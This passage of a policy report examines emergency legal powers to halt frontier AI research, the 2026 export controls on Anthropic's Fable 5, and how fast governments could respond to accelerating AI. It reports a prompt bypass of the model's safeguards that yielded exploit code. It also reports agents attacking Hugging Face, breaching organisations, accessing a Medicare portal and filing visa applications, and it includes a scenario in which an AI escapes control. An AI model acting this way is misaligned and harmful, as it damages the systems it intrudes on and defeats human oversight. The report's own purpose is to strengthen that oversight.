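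*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as chilly. The politics may change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. They could pass a bill but might meet resistance from the White House, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

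A short waiting period for every frontier developer could be a sensible starting point, because nobody has to certify that an intelligence explosion has begun. A 14-day wait would add little to development cycles at today's speeds, or in the future if the sceptics are right and cycles stay long. If AI shortened cycles to a month, the same wait would make each one almost 50% longer, and officials would have a clear reason to extend it to 60 days. Blocking a training run would be very disruptive from the first day, so a government should have much stronger evidence before doing it.

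## Legal powers governments could use in an emergency

Congress has never passed a law for halting an AI training run. A US president who wanted to stop one would have to broadly interpret a statute written for wartime production, sanctions, exports or telephone networks. These laws are most useful at the lower end of an escalation ladder, because they let officials quickly demand information and cut off foreign users. They give little clear authority over research that American staff do inside an American company.

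| Power | Legal test | Who invokes it | Speed | Does it reach research inside a company? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Necessary or appropriate for national defence | The president, usually through an agency | Days or weeks | Yes for information and inspection. A halt would be a stretch | Mostly temporary. A 2018 renewal ran to 30 September 2025, so its force depends on later extensions |
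| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | A declared emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad | The president | The same day | Only where a foreigner has an interest | Permanent, but the Supreme Court read it narrowly in February 2026 |
| Export control law | A transfer of controlled goods, software or technology to a foreigner | The Commerce Department | The same day, by private letter | It can bar foreign staff, but not Americans | Permanent |
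| Communications Act, section 706 | War or a threat of war for wired networks, and a wider range of emergencies for radio | The president | The same day | Only by cutting off or taking over networks | Permanent, and untested against the internet |
| Court order | A legal claim, and usually a risk of irreparable harm | The Justice Department or an agency | Hours or days | Yes, if some law supplies the claim | No federal statute makes automated research a ground |

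### Demanding information and inspecting companies

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the best existing tool for finding out what a company is doing. It lets the president require reports, take sworn testimony, and inspect records and premises. Its definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. President Biden relied on the act for his 2023 reporting order. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order.

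The revocation did not change the act, so a president could still use it to ask about research automation before anyone is harmed. However, the information power is one of the parts of the act that lapse unless Congress renews them, which makes it an unreliable basis for a warning system that needs data every quarter.

A company could also contest an inspection. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a business must normally have the chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand to search its records. The Court allows exceptions for emergencies and for a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms sales. AI development is not yet one of those industries, so a surprise inspection would need a warrant or an emergency.

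### Restricting access and exports

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), passed in 1977, is the usual legal basis for US sanctions. After declaring an emergency, the president can block transactions and freeze property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president could use this power to stop a US company from renting computing power to a Chinese laboratory. IEEPA is poorly suited to automated research within the United States, because the threat, the staff and the servers may all be American. Government lawyers might point to a developer's foreign investors, but a court could well reject that as a pretext.

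IEEPA also bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Partly for this reason, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers IEEPA an even weaker basis than export law for restricting access to a model. The Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* in February 2026 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The case did not concern AI, but it suggests that the court would also be reluctant to read an unstated power to halt research into the same words.

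Export control law, which rests mainly on a 2018 statute, can restrict how a company shares technology even with its own staff. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by sending it an "is-informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the department has often used these private letters to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, sometimes before issuing a public rule.

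### Halting research or taking over a data centre

The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies put defence orders ahead of other work, and allocate materials, services and facilities. Officials could try to fill a developer's data centre with government safety tests, which would leave less computing power for automated research. This would be an indirect way to stop a training run, and the act limits the government's control over civilian markets. A permanent section of the act might be more useful. It protects companies from antitrust claims when they coordinate under an approved agreement, which could help rival developers that wanted to slow down together.

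Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president close wired communication facilities, or have the government take them over, if he proclaims a state or threat of war. The government must pay the owners fair compensation. Cutting a data centre's outside connections would stop customers from using its models and might contain an AI agent that was attacking other systems. A training run there could continue unless it depended on links to other sites.

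The US president has no general power to seize a company. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most US steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him within eight weeks, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, because no statute authorised the seizure. One law does let the government take over a plant that refuses certain orders for the armed forces, but it is meant to obtain supplies rather than to stop dangerous work.

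A court can act faster than most agencies. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side. The order can last 14 days and be extended once. But the judge needs a law to enforce. If a developer had honestly reported that AI did nearly all of its research, and had broken no rule, the Justice Department would struggle to say what the judge should prohibit.

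### The Fable 5 export controls

The government has used one of these powers against a frontier model. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later the Commerce Department placed export controls on both.

The concern came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors. Its researchers had found prompts that got around Fable's safeguards and led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Nolan (2026) reports in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. He spoke to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, the same day and said that the hacking abilities of other companies' models worried him too.

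Officials contacted Dario Amodei around midday on 12 June and held three calls with him. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, citing Politico, reports conflicting accounts of that afternoon. A White House official said the National Security Agency had seen enough evidence of a serious vulnerability, and that the controls were a last resort after hours of asking for cooperation. A person familiar with Anthropic's position said the government gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the models, without detailing the threat.

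The letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, about a day after Jassy's call. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions cited in the letter. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Applying the second provision to every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons, was unprecedented.

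The main legal doubt is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all, since the user receives answers but never the model's weights. The department issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. The department could reply that someone who asks enough questions can use the answers to train a copy of the model. A Harvard Law Review piece questions this argument, because the deemed-export rule excludes compiled software even though skilled engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it.

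Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the authority at least plausible and suggests that some answers, such as working attack code, could themselves be controlled technology. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the government's case persuasive on practical grounds, because officials who fear that a dangerous ability is spreading may need to stop it before settling the technical argument.

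No court decided the question. A legal software company with staff in Canada sued on 23 June but dropped the case after the controls ended (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the court review that agency decisions usually face, so a challenger has to show that the department exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution.

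The controls ended in two stages. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, he lifted the controls on both models. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic promised in return to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models.

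Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but refuses more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could write the same exploit, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the order did little to keep that ability from attackers. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and officials may have worried about what else the bypass could unlock. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* relays a report that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the bypass. Anthropic disputed this and said officials had never raised it with the company.

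Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risk, not on a phone call. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that such letters, unlike licence decisions, do not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Skipping that sign-off made a one-day response possible but removed a check that might have caught a mistake.

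The episode suggests that a government can act quickly, but it is a poor template for dealing with automated research. Export controls restrict who can use a model, and the order left Anthropic's American staff free to keep using both models to build their successors. It could also have slowed the repair of the safeguards by barring foreign researchers who might have helped. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the difficulty to a legal system built to control things rather than access to capabilities.

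### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Anthropic was already in court with the same administration. The Pentagon had wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but the company refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. When the talks failed, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) quotes both statements.

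In letters dated 3 March 2026, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This was the first such designation of an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Anthropic filed two lawsuits six days later, because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes that lead to different courts:

- Under the first statute, which covers defence purchasing, a federal judge in California suspended the designation on 26 March. The government appealed. In late August a judge again ruled against the blacklist, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected another appeal.
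- Under the second, which covers federal purchasing more widely, an appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to pause the designation. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The case was still open in late August.

The designation could therefore be blocked under one law and in force under another. It was also narrower than Hegseth had announced. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, by the law firm Wiley, the Justice Department conceded in court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, and even as a general tool for writing software for a defence system.

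The Pentagon's purchasing ban is relevant because officials used a security power in a dispute over contract terms. They did not impose it to make AI development safer, and a purchasing ban cannot halt research. At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that Hegseth had a duty to try less intrusive measures first, such as not buying the product, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

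### The Super Intelligence Force

In October the administration created a Super Intelligence Force, and Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026). The force's first directive told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Ashley Gold, 2026) links the directive to an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing.

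A White House body can bind a private company only if a statute gives it that authority, and the voluntary accord of September gives it none. Companies may comply anyway because they have seen how quickly the Commerce Department can act. The larger gap for research automation is that the directive covers only rogue behaviour, so it does not apply to an AI system that speeds up research as its developer intended.

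### Powers in Europe, Britain and China

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, test a model and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can send the office a formal alert about a dangerous model, which is close to a built-in warning trigger.

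These powers are clearer than the American ones and come with a better process, but the act excludes research and development that takes place before a model goes on sale. The Commission therefore has no clear power to halt a training run or to withdraw a model that a company uses only for its own research.

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is much broader. Ministers can make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, the need is urgent, and existing law may not be enough. They can act when the emergency is only "about to occur". The regulations can do almost anything an act of Parliament can, including prohibiting an activity or requisitioning property, so they could probably halt research at a London laboratory. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though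 ministers can make new ones.

The government did not use this power even for COVID-19, and passed a specific law instead. A doubling in the pace of research would be hard to present as an imminent threat to life, and British regulations could not shut down a data centre in Texas. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would let ministers give directions to large data centres when a threat to their systems endangers national security, but this is better suited to a cyberattack than to a tenant's accelerating research.

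China's Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, covers natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and threats to public security. It grades incidents by severity and lets local and national authorities restrict activities and requisition property. The Cybersecurity Law allows temporary limits on network communications during major security incidents. China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators suspend a service but, like the EU's act, exempt models that a company does not offer to the public.

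In practice, Chinese officials depend less on specific statutes, because companies rarely defy them and courts rarely overrule them. These officials could probably stop a training run faster than any Western government. With so few checks, they could also more easily stop one for the wrong reasons or let a favoured company continue in secret.

### What the US Constitution would allow

A new statute would solve many of the American problems, but it would still have to respect rights to speech, property and due process.

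Courts have sometimes treated software as speech but have not settled whether a model's answers qualify. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. He relied on a statute that specifically protected nuclear secrets, and the government dropped the case six months later, after similar information appeared elsewhere. A halt to training should be easier to defend than a ban on publication, because it restricts a dangerous activity rather than a message. It would be hard to defend if a company could show that officials were punishing it for its opinions.

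The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. A short halt would probably not count as a taking. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. Placing inspectors permanently inside a company is more likely to count as one, since in 2021 the court found that California had taken property by giving union organisers regular access to farms. The court made an exception for safety inspections required as a condition of a licence or permit, which is a practical reason to make accepting embedded inspectors a licence condition.

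Due process normally requires a hearing before the government acts, but the courts allow exceptions in an emergency. A 1977 mining law lets federal inspectors stop work immediately if they find an imminent danger to the public. The mine's operator can then ask for temporary relief, and the government must decide within five days. The Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 1981. It is a good precedent for AI research, although an AI inspector might have only a forecast of danger rather than physical evidence such as a failing dam.

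### How a government could favour one company

Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use such powers to slow every company but one. The events of 2026 show how this might happen under existing law. The administration restricted Anthropic's models over a bypass that, according to the company, exposed only capabilities that rival models also had. Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026) relays a report that other companies were unlikely to face similar restrictions. Hegseth, whose department was fighting Anthropic in court, publicly celebrated the order.

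There is also evidence against favouritism. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at the government's request. According to the White House adviser David Sacks, officials wanted Fable back on the market once Anthropic had fixed the problem, and they lifted the controls in under three weeks. But OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received an order, and neither company had a published standard for checking whether they had been treated alike. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

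Favouritism matters more when research is accelerating. If two equally advanced companies are both progressing at twice the old pace and officials halt one for 60 days, the other makes what used to be four months of progress. The leading US companies are so close together that a single order could decide which of them stays ahead.

Officials may not need to issue the order. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary testing scheme. This implied threat may persuade a reluctant developer to let the government test its models, which is useful for safety. It could also persuade the developer to accept the Pentagon's contract terms, and the public would see only a voluntary agreement.

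### A power built for the purpose

ARI has proposed the most detailed replacement. Senior officials in named offices could order a developer to halt development, internal deployment or release, to take specific safety measures, or to recall a model. The order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force while the court considered the request on a fast schedule, but would lapse after a fixed period if the court had not ruled. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold the order. Either side could appeal.

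Under this procedure, the Fable order would have lapsed at 5:21 pm on Monday 15 June unless the government had gone to court. Officials would have had to show a judge why the bypass was dangerous, and Anthropic could have presented its tests of weaker models. The government might still have won, but it could not have kept the controls in place for 18 days based only on a private letter.

ARI's evidence test would be hard to meet for research automation. A judge might not recognise any imminent harm from a company whose research pace had tripled, and by the time harm was imminent, a halt could be too late. ARI's second route partly solves this by requiring each developer's safety framework to cover automated AI research, state the conditions for stopping development and meet minimum federal standards. A regulator could then enforce a limit agreed in advance without having to prove that a catastrophe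 was near. The highest level of an escalation ladder should use this route wherever possible.

The proposal says less about favouritism. Rozenshtein notes that Amodei, too, wants "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Three additions would help:

- Each order should state the measurement or behaviour behind it, and officials should have to check every other frontier developer against the same standard within a few days.
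- An inspector general should review every order, and every decision not to issue one when a developer has met the conditions.
- Officials should publish the reasons within a fixed period, leaving out only details that would help attackers or competitors.

Governments could start some of this without a new halt power. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could use an existing temporary category in the export rules to publish technical criteria for models of concern. Every developer would then know what could lead to restrictions. Congress could also finish the bill on remote access, which would settle whether export law allows orders like the Fable order, though the bill would still not cover research by American staff.

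Judges would need help evaluating the evidence, much of which would be secret and highly technical. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court already reviews classified applications and can appoint outside experts to advise it. A similar court could keep trade secrets from competitors while giving the developer a chance to answer the government's case.

The law should also distinguish between stopping a training run and withdrawing a released model. Developers save copies of a model during training, so a company that halts a run for three days can usually resume from the last copy and lose little beyond the idle computing time. Anthropic says that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model it withdrew in June. It would be reasonable to let officials order a three-day halt on fairly weak evidence, but to require much stronger evidence to withdraw a model that the public already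 uses.

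## How quickly governments could respond

A legal power to halt AI research helps only if officials use it in time. Whether they can do so depends on how fast AI is progressing and how long the government takes to act. If AI progresses at twice today's pace, a government that takes six months to respond will face a year's worth of progress at today's pace. If AI progresses at ten times today's pace, it will face five years' worth.

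### How fast the pace could rise

Most forecasts of the pace depend on *r*, the returns to research effort. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) defines *r* so that doubling research effort multiplies software quality by 2^r. Quality therefore doubles if *r* is 1 and rises about 2.6-fold if *r* is 1.4.

After full automation, *r* also determines how long each doubling of quality takes. Each doubling takes as long as the last if *r* is 1, and less time if *r* is above 1, because the AI workforce then grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

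Ho and Whitfill use published papers as a proxy for research effort, and their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals start lower for computer vision (0.73) and reinforcement learning (0.38).

Chan and colleagues turn these estimates into a timetable. Averaging the three fields gives 1.40 for λ, the payoff from extra effort, and 1.01 for β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of software quality *A* varies as A^(λ−β), so each doubling of quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling then takes only 76% as long. After about 8.5 doublings, the growth rate is ten times what it was at the start. The authors assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on recent improvements in training efficiency. Nine doublings therefore take

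4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, AI companies would make as much progress in about five weeks as they now make in a year. Most of the acceleration comes late. On the same assumptions, the pace would double after about nine months, reach four times its starting level after 14, and ten times after 17. An official who extrapolated the first nine months in a straight line would badly underestimate the next nine.

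The timetable is sensitive to *r*. If *r* were 1.1 instead of about 1.4, meaning that ideas got harder to find somewhat faster, the same method would give about four years. The calculation also starts at full automation, which has not happened, and assumes that twice the software quality means twice the research effort. Existing estimates of *r* are based on how efficiently companies train models, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it runs them. Nobody knows whether research improves the two kinds of efficiency at similar rates.

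Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to account for some of this uncertainty in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025). They estimated about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

### What could hold the pace down

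Chan and colleagues' timetable leaves out limits on computing power, which could prevent the acceleration altogether. Ho and Whitfill include these limits using a standard formula in which computing power makes up about two-thirds of research input. This divides all their estimates of *r* by three, to roughly 0.4 to 0.6, and the feedback loop fades. Cunningham and colleagues point out that shortages of human researchers, or of computing power for running and training models, could also weaken the loop.

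The main question is whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024 as the relative prices of the two changed. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if a company can easily replace one with the other and zero if it can't at all.

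The two models lead to opposite conclusions. In the simpler one, the elasticity is 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion. In the other, useful experiments must grow along with the largest AI models, and the estimated elasticity is indistinguishable from zero. If it is zero, a million extra AI researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

We can't tell from the data which model is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, but testing the second model requires measuring that number.

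A bottleneck might also take effect too late to help a government. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson discusses a common formula in which scarce computing power limits research. With one plausible setting, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would still speed up software progress about 30-fold. At that pace, a six-month delay in responding would span about 15 years of software progress at the earlier rate.

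Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that an AI system has to finish an improvement before the next system can build on it. This is another limit, which the standard equations miss because they treat improvement as continuous. Ord calls the time for one such cycle the generation time. In the standard model with *r* above 1, progress heads towards infinity by a fixed date, but Ord shows that this can happen only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. For example, if the first generation took two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, infinitely many generations would fit into four years.

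Ord considers it very unlikely that real generation times can shrink like this. An AI agent might improve its own tools in seconds, but better initial training takes months and new chipmaking equipment can take decades. Each improvement loop probably has a minimum time. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up while generation times fell, then settle at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off as improvements ran out.

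None of this makes the process slow enough to be safe. Ord points out that even without an explosion, a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. He also shows that without strong assumptions, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. A government that waited for proof of an explosion might therefore not act until it was over.

Generation time is also a useful unit for measuring a government's delays. A six-month response lets two generations pass if a company needs three months for each, and six if it needs one month. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and later reinforcement learning. These figures should be easier to audit than *r*, because training runs have start and end dates.

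### How long a response would take today

A government's response takes time at five stages: detection, notification, certification, decision and enforcement. No government has yet had to respond to a milestone in research automation, so the best evidence comes from related events.

Developers can be slow to notice what their own systems have done. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in tests dating back to April. Both cases involved intrusions, whose victims may raise the alarm, but faster research has no victim to do so. The closest evidence of how long a developer might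 take to recognise it is the 118 days between 15 July, when METR thought Anthropic's models might already have met the company's threshold, and Anthropic's declaration on 10 November.

A company may also wait to tell the government what it knows. In August 2026, OpenAI learned that one of its agents had accessed an Australian Medicare portal, but it did not tell the government until 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. A 72-hour rule like New York's would have required a much faster report, if it had covered the incident. A developer that takes weeks to report access to a public health system may take longer to report something that has harmed nobody and that it considers commercially sensitive.

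Certification can take even longer. METR took eleven weeks to assess Anthropic's pace, with the company's cooperation. A government team that started with no knowledge of the company and had to negotiate for each document would probably take longer.

Decisions can be remarkably fast by comparison, provided that the danger is visible and someone already has the authority to act:

- On 11 September 2001, US air traffic managers ordered every civilian aircraft in American airspace to land about an hour after the first plane hit the World Trade Center.
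- In March 2023, regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank the day after depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion. Two days later, the government guaranteed all of the bank's deposits.
- In March 2019, the United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second fatal crash.

The last two cases also show how much time a government can lose before an emergency is obvious. Bank supervisors had 31 unresolved warnings about Silicon Valley Bank when it failed. The first 737 MAX crash came four and a half months before the grounding. With research automation, an equally obvious event might come only after the best time to act.

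Decisions take longer when officials need a new law. In 2008, Congress enacted a $700 billion financial rescue 18 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, which is very fast for a major law. The House had rejected an earlier version, and falling share prices helped change some members' minds. A report that AI research had doubled in speed might make share prices rise, so legislators might not face the same pressure to act.

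The table adds up the delays. The figures for an unprepared government come from the cases above, and those for a prepared government are illustrative targets.

| Step | Unprepared | Basis | Prepared | What would make it possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 118 days | Anthropic's possible delay in recognising its threshold | 30 days | Monthly reports near a milestone |
| Notification | 25 days | Middle of the range for the Medicare incident | 3 days | A legal deadline |
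| Certification | 77 days | METR's assessment | 14 days | Evaluators already inside the company |
| Decision | 18 days | The 2008 rescue law | 1 day | Existing authority and a drafted order |
| Enforcement | 14 days | The company wins one temporary restraining order | 1 day | A procedure that companies have rehearsed |
| Total | 252 days | | 49 days | |

At double today's pace, AI research would advance during the unprepared government's delay by as much as it now does in about 17 months, and during the prepared government's delay by as much as it now does in about three. At ten times the pace, the figures would be almost seven years and 16 months.

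The total for an unprepared government could be too high. If the July models did not meet the threshold, the true detection delay was shorter. Some steps can also overlap. If outsiders checked the data, as METR did, while the company was still deciding, the total would fall to 175 days, or just under six months. The total could also be too low, because a developer that wanted to hide the speed-up could take far longer than 118 days to admit it.

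The pace would also keep rising while officials worked. In Chan and colleagues' model, a government that acted 175 days after the pace doubled would face a pace about five times today's level, while one that acted after 49 days would face about 2.4 times today's level.

### How ready the US government was

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how the US government would handle such a crisis. It used scenario analysis, writing a plausible story and asking at each point who would notice and what they could do. In the first scenario, a company's AI assistant has already made its research two to three times as fast, and a new model raises the speed-up to ten times. Safety staff ask for a pause, but the company's leaders refuse because a less careful rival might catch up. Some employees want to warn the government but don't know whom to contact. The AI surpasses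 the best human scientists within a few days to a few months and escapes control.

In the first 48 hours of the proposed response, the government would halt development of the dangerous system, secure its weights against theft, and bring together experts in AI and national security. The hard part would be detecting the danger and preparing for it beforehand. In 2024, officials relied mainly on developers voluntarily giving them access to test models and on President Biden's reporting rules, which no longer exist. The paper also found that the government's National Preparedness Report did not mention AI risks and that agencies' responsibilities needed clarifying.

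A story like this can expose gaps, but it cannot show how likely the crisis is or how officials would behave. The paper also barely discusses the legal basis for the halt, and a dispute over authority could easily use up the 48 hours. Its most useful conclusion is that the best time to intervene is before the rapid acceleration, when the company in the story is still working at two to three times its old pace. METR's estimate for Anthropic is 1.9, just below that range.

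### Why the ability to act may expire

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments that delay could permanently lose the ability to restrain AI development, even if they later decide that they need to.

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips. A government can find these chips because most of them are in a few large data centres. Running the finished model may take only a few chips. If the model can automate AI research, someone with a small cluster could use it to discover better algorithms, so a government would have to monitor small clusters as well as large data centres. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because its files are easy to copy and officials could not prove that every copy was gone.

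Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power required for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 58,000 after six months. If progress were ten times faster, those six months would bring five years' worth of progress. The model would then need only about 400 chips, and a rule that covered only very large data centres would no longer apply to it.

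Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose control, and sorts them by how hard they would be to reverse:

- Five would be almost impossible to reverse, including algorithmic progress, a new and more efficient type of AI, and the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model.
- Six would be difficult to reverse, such as the spread of untracked chips and society's growing dependence on AI.
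- Four would be reversible, including the political influence of AI companies and countries' refusal to accept inspections.

Barnett acknowledges that nobody can say where the point of no return lies, so the argument gives no deadline. Many of the 15 changes would make restraint more expensive or intrusive, but not impossible. The analysis also assumes that governments would control AI mainly by limiting computing power, so it matters less for rules based on legal liability or company reports, which offer less certainty but do not require officials to find every chip. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development, but readers can accept the argument for keeping that option open without agreeing that governments should use it.

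Governments should therefore choose early measures partly by considering what would be harder or impossible to do later. Officials can tighten a weak reporting rule next year, but they have no way to recall a model once anyone can download it. Recording who buys large numbers of AI chips is much easier now, while a few factories make nearly all of them, than it would be after years of resale and smuggling.

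### What would shorten the delay

Detection and certification take up 195 of the unprepared government's 252 days, so emergency powers alone would achieve much less than standing access to companies' data and staff. Regular reports and embedded evaluators would provide about three-quarters of the savings in the table. Wasil and colleagues also recommend a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency, and regular interviews with researchers at frontier companies, for example monthly at the leading three to five. Researchers are often the first to notice an unexpected trend, and an interview can reveal it before it appears in a quarterly figure.

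Pre-delegated authority would save less time in an ordinary case, but it matters greatly if the alternative is a new law. Such authority can still require several officials to approve a decision. The boards of two agencies and the treasury secretary, in consultation with the president, had to approve the guarantee for Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, and they all did so within a weekend. By contrast, the Fable 5 order was issued roughly a day after the first warning, without sign-off from other departments. Congress could require several signatures on an order to halt AI research and still allow a decision within a day or two if it named the officials and their deputies in advance.

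Orders drafted in advance save officials from inventing a policy during a crisis. In April 2008, two US Treasury officials wrote a plan called "Break the Glass" for rescuing banks, and the department drew on it when the crisis came that September. But the Treasury still had to ask Congress for the power and the money, so a draft saves little time without the authority to use it. An order for AI research could settle the legal basis and the appeal procedure in advance and leave blanks for the company, the training run and the evidence. Lawyers could then challenge the template before an emergency. The US government has long kept secret draft orders for events such as a nuclear attack, so the method is feasible, but secrecy would make mistakes or abuses harder to find.

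Drills could show whether the rest of the plan works. In 2019, the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an influenza pandemic exercise with several federal agencies and 12 states. A draft report that October described confusion over who was in charge and trouble obtaining supplies. Both problems reappeared during COVID-19 a few months later. Drills are therefore of limited use unless someone has the money and authority to fix the problems they reveal.

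Exercises about AI provide less evidence. In 2024, the organisers of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies, published lessons from 43 sessions. They found that races between players destabilised the game and that unexpected crises could abruptly change its course. These are useful warnings about incentives, but the game did not measure how quickly a real agency could read a notice, verify it and deliver an order. Chan and colleagues recommend more war games about an intelligence explosion. Governments should time each step in these exercises and sometimes give players ambiguous data or a company that refuses to cooperate, to avoid repeating the mistake of the nuclear drills that followed the same sequence almost every time.

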